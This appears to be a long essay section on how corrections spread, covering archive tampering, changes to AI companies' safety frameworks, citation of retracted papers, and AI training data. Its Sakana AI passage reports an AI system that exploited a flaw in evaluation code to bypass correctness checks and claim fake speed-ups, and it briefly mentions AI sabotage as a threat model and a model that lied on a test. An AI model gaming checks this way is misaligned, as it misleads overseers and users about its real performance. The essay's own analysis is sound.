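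Archive.today, which removes a page's interactive features, was the only archive whose stored copies the researchers could not alter, but its own operator altered some of them. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) describes how the site began using its visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with traffic in January 2026. On 18 February, while Wikipedia's editors debated their response, evidence emerged that the operator had replaced an alias with the name of the blog's owner in some archived pages. According to Tom's Hardware, these were copies of a third party's blog post that the blogger had referred to in an article about the attack. On 20 February the editors agreed to stop using the site and to remove almost 700,000 links to it.

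Some editors objected that this was a single case with unusual circumstances, and that many of the pages had no other archived copy. They were probably right that most of the copies are accurate. But a reader has no good way to tell which ones are, and an operator who has changed pages to pursue a quarrel could do it again. The Internet Archive, which is unconnected to Archive.today despite the similar name, has also had security problems. In October 2024 attackers stole a database of 31 million users' login details and defaced its homepage, although Kirchner and colleagues don't mention any changes to stored pages in their account of the attack.

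An archive operator's edits can be very hard to see. To demonstrate this, Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2017) set up a private archive and saved a NASA page about carbon dioxide. In August 2017 the archived page showed a level of 406.31 parts per million. In October the same copy, with the same capture date, showed 270.31.

Computer scientists normally detect this kind of change with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different hash. But for archived pages, a different hash is almost no evidence of tampering, because the hash often changes for other reasons. Aturban, Klein and colleagues, in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, downloaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times each over 442 days. More than 88% of the pages gave at least two different hashes, and about one in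 six of those gave a different hash every time. The causes include banners that the archives add, scripts that run differently on each visit, and images that come from a different date than before.

Hashes are more useful for files that readers save themselves. If the team that cited the probe had saved the post on 4 March and published the file's hash that day, it could later prove that it had not altered the file since, but not that the file had originally matched the post.

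Doubts about archives also give people a way to disown what they wrote. In December 2017 the American television host Joy-Ann Reid apologised for old blog posts about gay people. When the blog drew more attention in April 2018, she claimed that someone had tampered with the blog, its archived copies or both. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies, but Aturban and colleagues point out that independent verification would have strengthened its case.

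For most readers, the best protection is a second copy held by a different organisation. If the copies differ, readers may not know which to trust. As Michael Nelson, a computer scientist who worked on both studies of archived pages, has pointed out, "The person with two archives is never sure." But that uncertainty is better than trusting a single altered copy. When two archives and a subscriber's email all contain the same sentence, a forger would have had to change all three, and few people will believe an author who denies having written it.

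## Tracking changes to AI companies' safety policies

Alignment researchers cite documents that AI companies publish and revise on their own websites. In a safety framework, a company explains which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card describes the tests on a particular model, and a risk report assesses the danger from a company's models as a whole.

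AI companies' safety policies belong to the research record because other work builds on their definitions. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether someone could train gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to reach a "High" level of dangerous ability. METR specified that the definition of "High" came from version 2 of OpenAI's safety framework. If OpenAI redefines "High", readers who look up only the new definition may misread the older finding. In version 2, OpenAI also cites Anthropic's policy and says Meta's framework helped shape its own criteria.

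### OpenAI's list of changes

OpenAI released version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, replacing a version from December 2023. It announced the update in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and an appendix to the new version lists 12 "key changes".

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the list omitted one change. The framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote his complaint on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Adler also said that he was happy overall to see an update, which OpenAI was not strictly required to make. The article includes no reply from OpenAI on fine-tuning.

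In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse" as well as base models. This extra training can make a model better at a harmful task, so tests of the base model alone may underestimate what an attacker could do with it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that tests should approximate the most an attacker could get out of the model with the access attackers are likely to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Anyone who has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can train it further. According to a footnote, fine-tuned versions of a model below the High level will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to expect them to be significantly more capable.

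Adler was largely right. OpenAI had removed the general promise but kept a narrower one for models whose weights it plans to release, such as gpt-oss-120b. In the closest item in its list of changes, OpenAI promises "more detail" on how it will bring out a model's full abilities but doesn't mention fine-tuning. Someone who read only the list would probably think the tests had become stricter.

Comparing the two texts turns up other omissions.

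| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | In the list of changes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned models | Test versions trained for misuse | Fine-tune for tests if the weights will be released | No |
| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before deployment, and during development if forecasts justify it | No |
| Unknown risks | A continual search for new kinds of catastrophic risk | Periodic reviews of the risk categories | No |
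| Persuasion | A tracked risk | Outside the framework | Yes |
| Safety drills | A task for the Preparedness team | Lower priority | Yes |

Effective compute, in the second row, is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The full 2023 text, which OpenAI (2023) called a "living document", includes the promise to test whenever effective compute more than doubled.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* also compared the versions and warned readers, "Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog." OpenAI promised to list only the key changes, but even such a list should have mentioned that a required test was dropped. That change is more important than the removal of the labels "low" and "medium", which the appendix does list even though OpenAI says they had played no part in its practice.

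The meaning of "High" also changed. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk *after* safeguards was "medium" or below. Under the 2025 version, "High" describes what the model can do *before* safeguards, and OpenAI can release a High model if the safeguards are good enough. Goldman and Kahn reported this as a loosening of the rules. Mowshowitz thought it made no functional difference, because both versions allowed the release of a dangerous model with sufficient safeguards. He is probably right about the rule on paper. However, OpenAI also stopped checking its safeguards by rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model, and now assesses each safeguard instead, a change that the list does include.

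In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had just determined that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a model that reaches this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. This requirement is the first thing to check when comparing the rewritten framework with the old one.

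### Anthropic's update log

Anthropic keeps a page of dated updates to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. As of late May 2026, the page linked to all eight published versions. For four of them, Anthropic (2026) also provided a redline, a copy that marks every changed word. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also contains its own changelog, and it commits the company to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect and recording the differences.

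The best changelog entries clearly describe changes that critics may dislike. For example, Anthropic used to promise to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but since July 2026 it has promised to share them with at least 200 employees. The changelog gives both rules and the reason for the change, which is that some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

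Anthropic logs changes to its safety policy both on a web page and in a changelog inside the policy, and the two don't always match. For version 2.1, from March 2025, the web page lists "minor updates" and a new commitment to reconsider the policy's danger thresholds at certain points. Only the changelog records that Anthropic was also dropping an older commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. For version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic describes two clarifications on the web page as not significantly changing the substance, but the changelog lists three points, one of which "involves some substantive changes". Readers should check both logs, and compare them with the redline where there is one.

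Version 3.0, from February 2026, was the largest revision but has one of the shortest entries. It is listed in both logs as a "comprehensive rewrite", with a reference to a post in which Anthropic (2026) discusses "some of the thinking behind the changes". There is no redline, and one might not have helped much because nearly every line would be marked. A table showing whether Anthropic had kept, changed or dropped each old commitment would have been more useful.

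The best-known complaint about the log concerns a footnote. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to protect model weights from theft. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

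Anthropic called this a "minor revision". An outside safety researcher objected that the new exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff, and that nobody outside the company could tell how many. It could also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. The researcher suspected that Anthropic had not met the old standard when it decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but acknowledged that temporary measures could have kept the company within the rules.

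Anthropic explains its reasoning in the changelog. The standard partly addressed the risk of amateurs using AI to make weapons, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards than to steal one. It also thought that so few employees could steal the weights that they didn't affect the risk much. The other danger was an AI sabotaging the company from within, which generally requires no theft. The critic replied that a stolen model could spread widely, and that less careful developers could use one to speed up their own AI research.

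Anthropic made this revision openly, with a version number, a dated entry and a redline, and the critic praised the company for making the change easy to see. The problems were the word "minor" and the timing. A commenter argued that a company may learn only at the last moment that its bar was too high, and can then reasonably lower it. The critic answered that the point of publishing a policy in advance is to let people object before the company applies it. The commenter was fairly sympathetic and suggested a short public comment period before each change. That seems a good solution for changes that weaken a commitment. Even two weeks would have given outsiders time to ask how many employees the footnote covered.

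### Outside trackers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, runs Watchtower, a public dashboard that tracks changes to safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents findings on four companies. Only the finding on Anthropic is mainly about a company changing its rules.

The other three are about companies that kept the text and, in Watchtower's view, didn't follow it:

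- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated it High in cybersecurity. The framework lists safeguards against misalignment for models at that level, but OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant them only for models that can also act alone over long periods.
- **Google** released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. It first said that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that it had run additional ones.
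- **xAI** promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released one that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a coding model.

The OpenAI case shows that a company can change what a rule means without editing it, which no changelog would record. OpenAI's reading has some basis, since long-range autonomy appears in the framework's description of the risk from High cybersecurity models. But the safeguard itself, in the next column of the same table, has no such condition.

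Gallagher doesn't explain how Watchtower detects edits. Another tracker, ConductAtlas (2026), keeps dated copies of web pages with a hash of each and counts the sentences that differ. On 11 August 2026 it recorded an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document about legal requirements, when OpenAI had only changed a link to a featured article on the web page. The article was dated 10 August, so the tracker caught the change quickly, but its summary said that the framework "now leads with" the article. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had revised its policy.

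According to the record, the page had eight sentences, so the tracker was evidently not comparing the framework itself, a PDF of about 20 pages. The tracker might therefore miss a revision to the PDF, but it can still detect changes that affect what readers find. A week later, ConductAtlas recorded that OpenAI had reorganised its main safety page and replaced the April 2025 Preparedness Framework with newer material in the list of featured resources.

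Automated trackers miss some changes and raise false alarms, and human readers bring their own views. The Midas Project is an advocacy group, and Gallagher uses Watchtower's findings to argue for minimum standards, independent checks and some barrier to weakening a commitment. The findings may still be right, but readers should compare them with the policy documents.

Gallagher writes that Anthropic's version 3.0 dropped "the core commitment to pause development" if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic did drop the unconditional commitment, arguing in the policy's introduction that the world may end up less safe if one company stops while others with weaker protections continue. But version 3.4 still commits the company to delaying development if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its close competitors have strong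 safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, is more favourable. It considers honesty about constraints better than commitments a company won't keep, but warns that others may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Legal duties to publish changes

Until recently, companies decided for themselves whether to announce a revision. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If a developer makes a "material" modification to it, the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers too small to deter companies of this size.

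Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give each update of their safety framework a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. They send the full framework to the EU's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to both sets of rules. In section 7, OpenAI promises to record material updates and the reasons for them in a changelog, and to publish the changelog within 30 days. Board committees or directors in the United States and Ireland will also see these updates. Section 7 doesn't mention version numbers, and the document doesn't seem to have a version number or a date. Readers have to take the date from the announcement, which OpenAI (2026) published on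 28 May.

### Changes that the rules leave out

The largest gap in the legal duties is that they may not cover the documents researchers cite most. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its document for SB 53 and the EU Code, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles legal requirements in separate documents. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's document for SB 53 is much thinner and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. The rules on publishing changes would probably not apply if OpenAI dropped another test from the Preparedness Framework or Anthropic narrowed another footnote in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

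OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release. OpenAI could therefore change those details without editing the legal document, and it is unclear whether that would count as a material update.

The company is the first to judge whether a change is "material". Anthropic considered its May 2025 change minor, but its critic disagreed. A developer in California that considered a similar change to its legally required framework minor might publish no justification for it.

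System cards have less protection against silent revision than frameworks do. SB 53's rule on modifications and the changelog that OpenAI promises in section 7 both cover the framework. OpenAI says when it will update its reports on individual models, but not how readers will learn what changed. A corrected test score in a system card could matter more to a researcher than a new paragraph on governance in a framework.

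Even where the California rule applies, the notice can come too late to affect a release. If a 30-day limit had governed the May 2025 change, Anthropic could have waited until 13 June to publish it, 22 days after releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's own policy of publishing changes by their effective date is stricter. SB 53 also doesn't require a company to keep the old version online, so a justification may describe a version readers can no longer open. OpenAI's 2023 framework is still on its server, and AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, has an unofficial copy. Without one of these copies, nobody could have checked Adler's complaint against the original wording.

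## Getting a correction to people who relied on the error

A published correction doesn't automatically reach people who have already read the old text. In the invented study of the lie-detecting probe, the team that cited the 94% figure has no particular reason to reopen the post, and people who read only that team's paper have even less. *Propagation* is the spread of a correction to the readers, papers and systems that took up the error. In journals, it usually starts with a notice, which literature indexes then record. The correction may then reach authors who are about to cite the work and, through them, later readers and AI systems. Most measurements of propagation come from retracted journal articles, mainly in medicine.

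### From the notice to the index

The large indexes record most formal retractions. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) looked up a random sample of 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work. OpenAlex had 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted.

Many authors don't look a paper up again before they cite it. They cite from a reference manager, a program that stores the details of papers and formats bibliographies, and their record may be years old. Some reference managers now warn users about retracted papers, but the warning depends on how the record got into the program. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* had downloaded the records of 47 retracted articles in bulk from Web of Science, a commercial index. The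 journal had clearly marked every article as retracted on its web page and PDF, but the bulk records had the words "Retracted Article" only in the field for the type of article, and EndNote, a widely used reference manager, gave no warning. This was one person's experience with one batch, but it shows that users can miss a retraction even when both the index and the reference manager handle retractions.

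Notices milder than a retraction may spread even less. In the same comments, the researchers whose study the article describes wrote that the publishers Springer Nature and Thieme had put many editors' notes on the web pages of suspect trials, and that indexes had not picked them up. A correction notice at the top of a blog post is closer to those notes than to a formal retraction.

### Citations after a retraction

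Of Gracia's 397 papers, 212 (53%) were cited at least once in work published a year or more after the retraction. These late citations totaled 2,210, a mean of 5.6 per paper, but the median was 1.

The mean is far above the median because a single paper had 637 of the late citations, or 29%. Without that paper, the mean would drop to about 4.0 and the median would still be 1. The median depends only on the middle paper, which is the 199th when all 397 are ranked from fewest late citations to most. That paper has one late citation, and the first 185 have none.

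The median describes a typical retracted paper, which other authors rarely cite. The mean is a better guide to how many citations are still being added, but it is much less certain (95% interval 3.2 to 9.4) because it depends heavily on a few papers. Someone with limited time to chase an error should therefore start by checking whether the text is one of the few that people cite heavily.

A late citation isn't necessarily a mistake, since an author may cite a retracted paper to warn about it. Gracia tried to check how citing articles used the papers, but the check failed its accuracy test. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) provides the best evidence, covering 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, the medical index. As in Gracia's study, the mean number of citations after the year of retraction (6.2) was higher than the median (2). In open-access articles, Hsiao and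 Schneider found 13,252 passages, usually single sentences, that cited a retracted paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 of these (5.4%) mentioned the retraction.

That percentage probably understates how many authors knew about the retraction, because an article that mentions it once and cites the paper again two pages later may count as one passage with a warning and one without. The rate also varies greatly from paper to paper in the earlier studies that Hsiao and Schneider collected.

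| Retracted papers | Later citations that mention the retraction |
| --- | --- |
| All in PubMed (Hsiao and Schneider's own count) | 722 of 13,252 (5.4%) |
| 81 dentistry papers | 37 of 685 (5.4%) |
| 46 psychology papers | 21 of 131 (16.0%) |
| Two papers on COVID-19 | 95 of 200 (47.5%) |
| Andrew Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine and autism, 2005–2010 | 123 of 322 (38.2%) |
| The same paper, 2011–2018 | 360 of 502 (71.7%) |

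*The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper partly in 2004 and fully in 2010, by which time the paper was notorious beyond medicine. Most authors who cited it after that mentioned the retraction. The 5.4% figure better represents papers whose retraction never made the news. Many of the 637 citations to Gracia's most cited paper could likewise be warnings, but nobody has checked.

Citation counts also miss people who picked up the error second-hand. In a case study described by Hsiao and Schneider, 35 articles repeated a retracted paper's methods or results after the retraction. Another 161 articles cited those 35, and 23 of the 161 relied on the retracted material without citing the original paper. Reference managers could not have flagged the problem in those 23, because their bibliographies did not include the retracted paper. People who read the work of the team that cited the invented probe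 are in the same position.

The Problematic Paper Screener's *Feet of Clay* tries to reach such readers by listing articles that cite retracted papers, and its author has posted public comments on more than 1,700 of these articles, according to *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026). That study followed 10.5 million biomedical papers from early 2024 to October 2026. Journals retracted 0.27% of those that cited one retracted paper and 0.035% of those that cited none. Part of the gap arises because some journals retract many papers at once. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work had roughly three times the odds of retraction. A retracted reference is therefore a good reason to reread the passage that relies on it, but little evidence about the rest of the article.

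### Whether a notice reduces citations

A retracted paper might have been cited much more without the retraction. To measure the effect of a retraction notice, researchers need to compare retracted papers with similar papers that were not retracted. The two main attempts to do this reached different conclusions.

A 2026 preprint by Hugo Studd and three colleagues, which Retraction Watch reported on, found "little evidence" that any type of notice had a meaningful effect on citations. The researchers followed 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition researcher, Zatollah Asemi, that they had reported to the journals in 2019 for problems such as irregular data. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, published expressions of concern about 38 and added other notices to 41. The remaining 70 had no notice. Citations to papers with and without notices rose for about four to five years after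 publication and then declined at a similar pace.

In *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) compared 5,256 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 with other papers from the same journal, year and discipline that had exactly as many citations up to the year of the retraction. Over the next five years, the retracted papers received clearly fewer citations than their matches, and the gap was larger for papers that had more citations before retraction.

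That result is partly arithmetic, because a paper expected to get 100 citations can lose more than a paper expected to get three. Memon and colleagues therefore also compared the losses as a share of expected citations. Papers with more than 30 earlier citations still lost a larger share than papers with one to eight, but papers with nine to 30 didn't differ significantly from either group. The evidence that retraction has a larger effect on highly cited papers is therefore strong for the number of citations prevented and weaker for the proportion.

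The study's idea comes from a computer model of gossip among scientists. Each simulated scientist has either never heard a false claim, believes it, or has heard that it was retracted. They meet in random pairs, and news of the retraction passes only to those who already believe the claim, because it would mean nothing to the others. Scientists share only recent news, so some believers never hear about the retraction. Late retractions work better in the model because when a retraction comes early, few people believe the claim yet, so few can receive the news and pass it on.

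That would be bad advice for an author, and Memon and colleagues warn against applying the model directly to real communities. Their data also give little support to the part about delay. Widely cited papers attracted more online attention when journals retracted them, but the time between publication and retraction had no significant effect on it.

A third comparison, by Mohasel Arjomandi, supports the view that retractions work. In each of the five years before the year of retraction, 11,788 retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as other papers from the same journal and year. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 the year after that. Because the comparison papers were the same age, ordinary ageing can't explain the drop.

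The Asemi study included only 23 full retractions, too few to outweigh these results on retractions. Its notices also came an average of five years after publication, when citations were at or near their peak and about to fall anyway. The 70 papers without notices were under suspicion too, so some researchers may also have avoided citing them. Jodi Schneider, who co-wrote the study of citing passages, told Retraction Watch that she was not convinced the finding would generalise. Studd and colleagues think it would, because the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers.

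But their finding is more worrying for milder notices, which made up 79 of the 102 notices in their study and have been studied much less. A full retraction seems to cut citations by half or more within two years. There is no comparable evidence that an expression of concern or an editor's note does the same, and authors on forums and blogs can mostly issue only these milder notices.

### Emailing people who cited the error

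If many authors never see a notice, somebody could send it to them. Two randomised trials have tested this.

The larger trial used RetractoBot, a system that emails authors to tell them they have cited a retracted article. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly divided almost 16,000 retracted articles into two groups. In January and February 2024, they sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited articles in one group, and sent none for the other. They waited three months, to avoid counting papers already in press, and then counted new citations of both groups for a year.

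The emails about the retractions made no significant difference to the mean citation rate, which was 0.007 lower in the group with emails (95% interval from 0.055 lower to 0.041 higher). Of the 15,667 people who answered a survey question, 80.6% had been unaware of the retractions. They may not be typical, since there was only about one answer for every 16 emails.

The trial was a demanding test because it counted new citations by anyone but emailed only people who had already cited the article. Someone citing it for the first time in 2025 would not have received an email, and many recipients may never have planned to cite it again. DeVito and colleagues also suggest that warnings in reference managers may already be having an effect, which would lower citations in both groups. The trial's plan, summarized in the Bennett Institute's *RetractoBot*, includes a second count after 24 months,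 so a slower effect could still appear.

The other trial aimed instead to get authors to fix what they had already published. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues started from 27 retracted osteoporosis and neurology trials by one research group. They found 88 systematic reviews and clinical guidelines that used these trials as evidence without mentioning the retractions. They judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of 45, in most cases substantially. Two of the 88 were corrected before the team began sending emails, which left 86.

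The researchers sent up to three emails about each of 86 publications. They decided at random whether to write to one author or up to three, and whether to include the journal's editor. They received replies about 44 of the publications. Writing to up to three authors raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, while including the editor made little difference.

A year later, only nine publications had a correction, and at least 36 of the 45 whose findings would probably change were still uncorrected. Neither the extra recipients nor the seriousness of the problem affected whether anyone took action. Every group in the trial received emails, so the trial can't show how many of the nine corrections would have happened without the emails.

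For the researcher with the faulty probe, these trials suggest that writing to the citing team is worthwhile but may not be enough. She should write to several of its members and ask for a specific change, such as a note beside the 94%. Neither trial tested asking for a specific change, but it would at least show the team what a correction involves.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia articles that cite retracted papers take years to fix, even though any editor who learns of a retraction can correct the page at once. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, examined 1,181 cases in which an English Wikipedia page cited a retracted paper. In 71.6% of them, the citation needed fixing. Editors had added the citation before the retraction in 51.5% of all cases, and afterwards without a warning in the text in 20.1%. In the other 28.4%, the text mentioned the retraction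 from the start.

These are shares of the citations that needed a repair at some point, so they don't mean 71.6% are still misleading. The median time to a repair was 3.68 years, counted from the day the paper was both retracted and cited on the page.

Shi and colleagues counted a repair only when an editor removed the citation or put a warning in the main text. They didn't count the warnings that a program called RetractionBot, which is separate from RetractoBot, adds to the reference lists of Wikipedia pages, because many readers never look at the references. A looser standard would give a shorter wait for repairs.

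Editors repaired citations sooner when the bot had flagged them. The flags may have prompted editors to act, though the study did not assign flags at random. Editors also more quickly repaired citations to open-access papers and to papers that received more attention on Twitter.

Wikipedia editors were slower to correct articles citing a retracted paper when that paper was heavily cited, which is the reverse of what Memon and colleagues found in journals. Shi and colleagues suggest that editors may hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative. The two results are compatible, because a scientist can leave a famous retracted paper out of their next article, whereas a Wikipedia editor has to rewrite a paragraph that someone else based on it.

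### AI training data and chatbots

A language model's training data may include a paper without its retraction notice. Gracia searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, and found about 12,200 of them, or about one in three. In a sample of 145 of these papers, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. Gracia matched papers by title and year, and about 3% of the matches were wrong.

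A retracted paper in a model's training data doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer. The model may not have memorized the paper, or its training data may also include criticism of it. Gracia tested how models handle corrected errors in European Union law, where the original text of an act stays public after an official correction. For example, the French text of one directive first required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, and the correction changed this to two years.

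Five models answered 59 questions about passages that had been corrected, without access to any documents. In 57% of the answers they gave neither version. When they gave one of the versions, it was the erroneous one 45% of the time. Gracia then showed the models both passages and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, little better than chance, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage had a label with its date and its status as the original or the correction, those four models chose correctly in at least 99% of cases.

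There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The study tested open models from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba, and the strongest current models may do better. One AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did nearly all the reading and judging. Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools for managing this kind of knowledge. A further test gave no evidence that the wrong answers came from the datasets in the study. Because the labels were in the question, the experiment doesn't show that labels in training data would help.

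An AI system that finds a corrected post may read only that page. If the author puts the correction and its date next to the claim, the system has the information it needs to tell the old figure from the new one. A system that reads only that page would miss a correction in a separate post or in a comment it doesn't load.

Chatbots can also recommend retracted work directly. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste (*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, 2026). It recommended a peer-reviewed study by the food researcher Brian Wansink as "the most directly relevant" and did not mention that the journal had retracted it in 2017. Wansink's study had 94 citations, 19 of them from after the retraction. Citation counts don't include people who heard about a study from a chatbot. This was one question to one chatbot, so it shows that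 the failure still happens but not how often. Gracia cites two earlier studies as evidence that chat models do not flag retractions.

### Sakana AI's speed-up claims

One recent correction in AI research was public enough to trace from start to finish. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI published a report on its website about a system that used language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia's chips. According to the announcement, the kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a standard software library for machine learning.

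The announcement of *The AI CUDA Engineer* led with the most extreme speed-ups, which turned out to be largely false. The report's own abstract gave a median speed-up of 1.52 times for the 186 tasks, out of 250, that the system had improved, and mentioned gains of 50 times or more only for particular operations.

Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the speed-ups, and within days Sakana AI apologised and promised a revised paper. It explained that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the check for correct results in a number of cases. A kernel can run very fast if it skips most of the work. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which reposts a headline from Nikkei Asia, quotes a preliminary estimate that the true gain was "closer to the 10% to 100% level". A gain of 100% is only a doubling, far below the 10 to 100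 times first claimed, but a hurried reader could easily mistake one range for the other because they have the same digits.

News outlets handled the correction differently. On 24 February, Halfacree (2025) put the company's statement above the original text of *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. This works well for anyone who opens the page, but the headline still includes "10-100×", so anyone who sees only a link or a search result sees the claim without the correction. NDTV also still lists a 21 February headline with the claim that the system "Can Speed Up Model Development and Deployment".

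The newsletter Import AI (2025) covered the claim on 24 February, a few days later than the news sites. Because of that delay, it could also describe the cheating, so its readers got the correction along with the claim.

The promised revision appeared seven months later as a new paper under a different title. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the Sakana AI team introduces a stricter test. On the old test, their newer system appeared to make kernels 3.13 times as fast on average. The average fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks with known loopholes. They also give examples of kernels with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

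The paper discusses cheating openly, but it isn't a correction notice for the February report. The 3.13 and 1.49 figures are for a newer system, so they don't replace any in the original. The abstract attributes the problem to loopholes in "existing kernel generation benchmarks" and doesn't mention that the company had published inflated results. The web address of the February announcement now leads to a page with the new paper's title and abstract, an example of content drift, so someone who follows an old link to check the "10 to 100 times" claim finds a different paper.

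The released kernels could also spread the error, because a model trained on kernels that cheat could learn to cheat too. *The AI CUDA Engineer* called the archive of kernels "verified", and the original project page suggests using it to train other models.

Most specialists seem to have learned of the correction. *EvoEngineer* (2025) reran Sakana AI's method as one of several ways of writing kernels that it compared. With Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, the best of three runs gave a speed-up below 2 times on 67 of 89 tasks and above 10 times on only four. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) still used the archive, because no other public collection of its size had comparable results. But for each of 59 problems, its researchers took the fastest supposedly correct kernel, checked whether it cheated or merely called PyTorch,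 and if so moved on to the next fastest. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) uses the episode as a case study of how tests fail.

*InfraRSI* (November 2026) lists both the February report and the September paper in its bibliography. Both entries give the year as 2025, and neither shows that the September paper resulted from the failure of the February work, so a later reader may still miss the connection unless they already know the history.

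These papers are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of later work took the correction into account. Conditions were also unusually favourable for spreading the correction, because the claim was famous, the error was embarrassing, and anyone with the right chip could test the public kernels. Memon and colleagues likewise found that retractions of well-known work spread further. A correction to a little-read post about a probe would have none of these advantages.

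### How forums and blogs may differ from journals

Informal venues have a clear advantage in speed. Sakana AI apologised within days, whereas journals took an average of five years to publish notices on Asemi's trials. An error that lasts a few days has less time to get into other people's work. According to the model that Memon and colleagues tested, an early correction also has fewer people to pass it on, but this matters less because fewer people have been misled.

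A second likely advantage is that the correction can be in the same place as the claim. Someone who follows a link to a corrected post sees the note, and usually the objections in the comments, without having to consult an index. This helps only people who go back to the post, not those who have an emailed copy or who read about the result in another paper.

The main disadvantage of forums is the lack of an index of corrections. Warnings in reference managers, RetractionBot on Wikipedia and the *Feet of Clay* list all depend on databases of formal retractions. These databases normally don't include forum posts that their authors have corrected or withdrawn, so readers learn of the correction only if they revisit the page or someone tells them. For alignment research, this probably outweighs the advantages whenever an error has spread beyond the forum where it started.

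Withdrawn arXiv preprints are somewhere in between. The paper has a permanent identifier and a public notice, but the notice is often vague, and other sites may not copy it. The citation figures for journal retractions could therefore be too low or too high for preprints. A researcher could check this fairly easily by taking the withdrawn papers in WithdrarXiv, the collection Rao and colleagues built, looking them up in OpenAlex, and counting the citations from a year or more after each withdrawal. The count would have to leave out papers that authors withdrew only because they had merged them into another.

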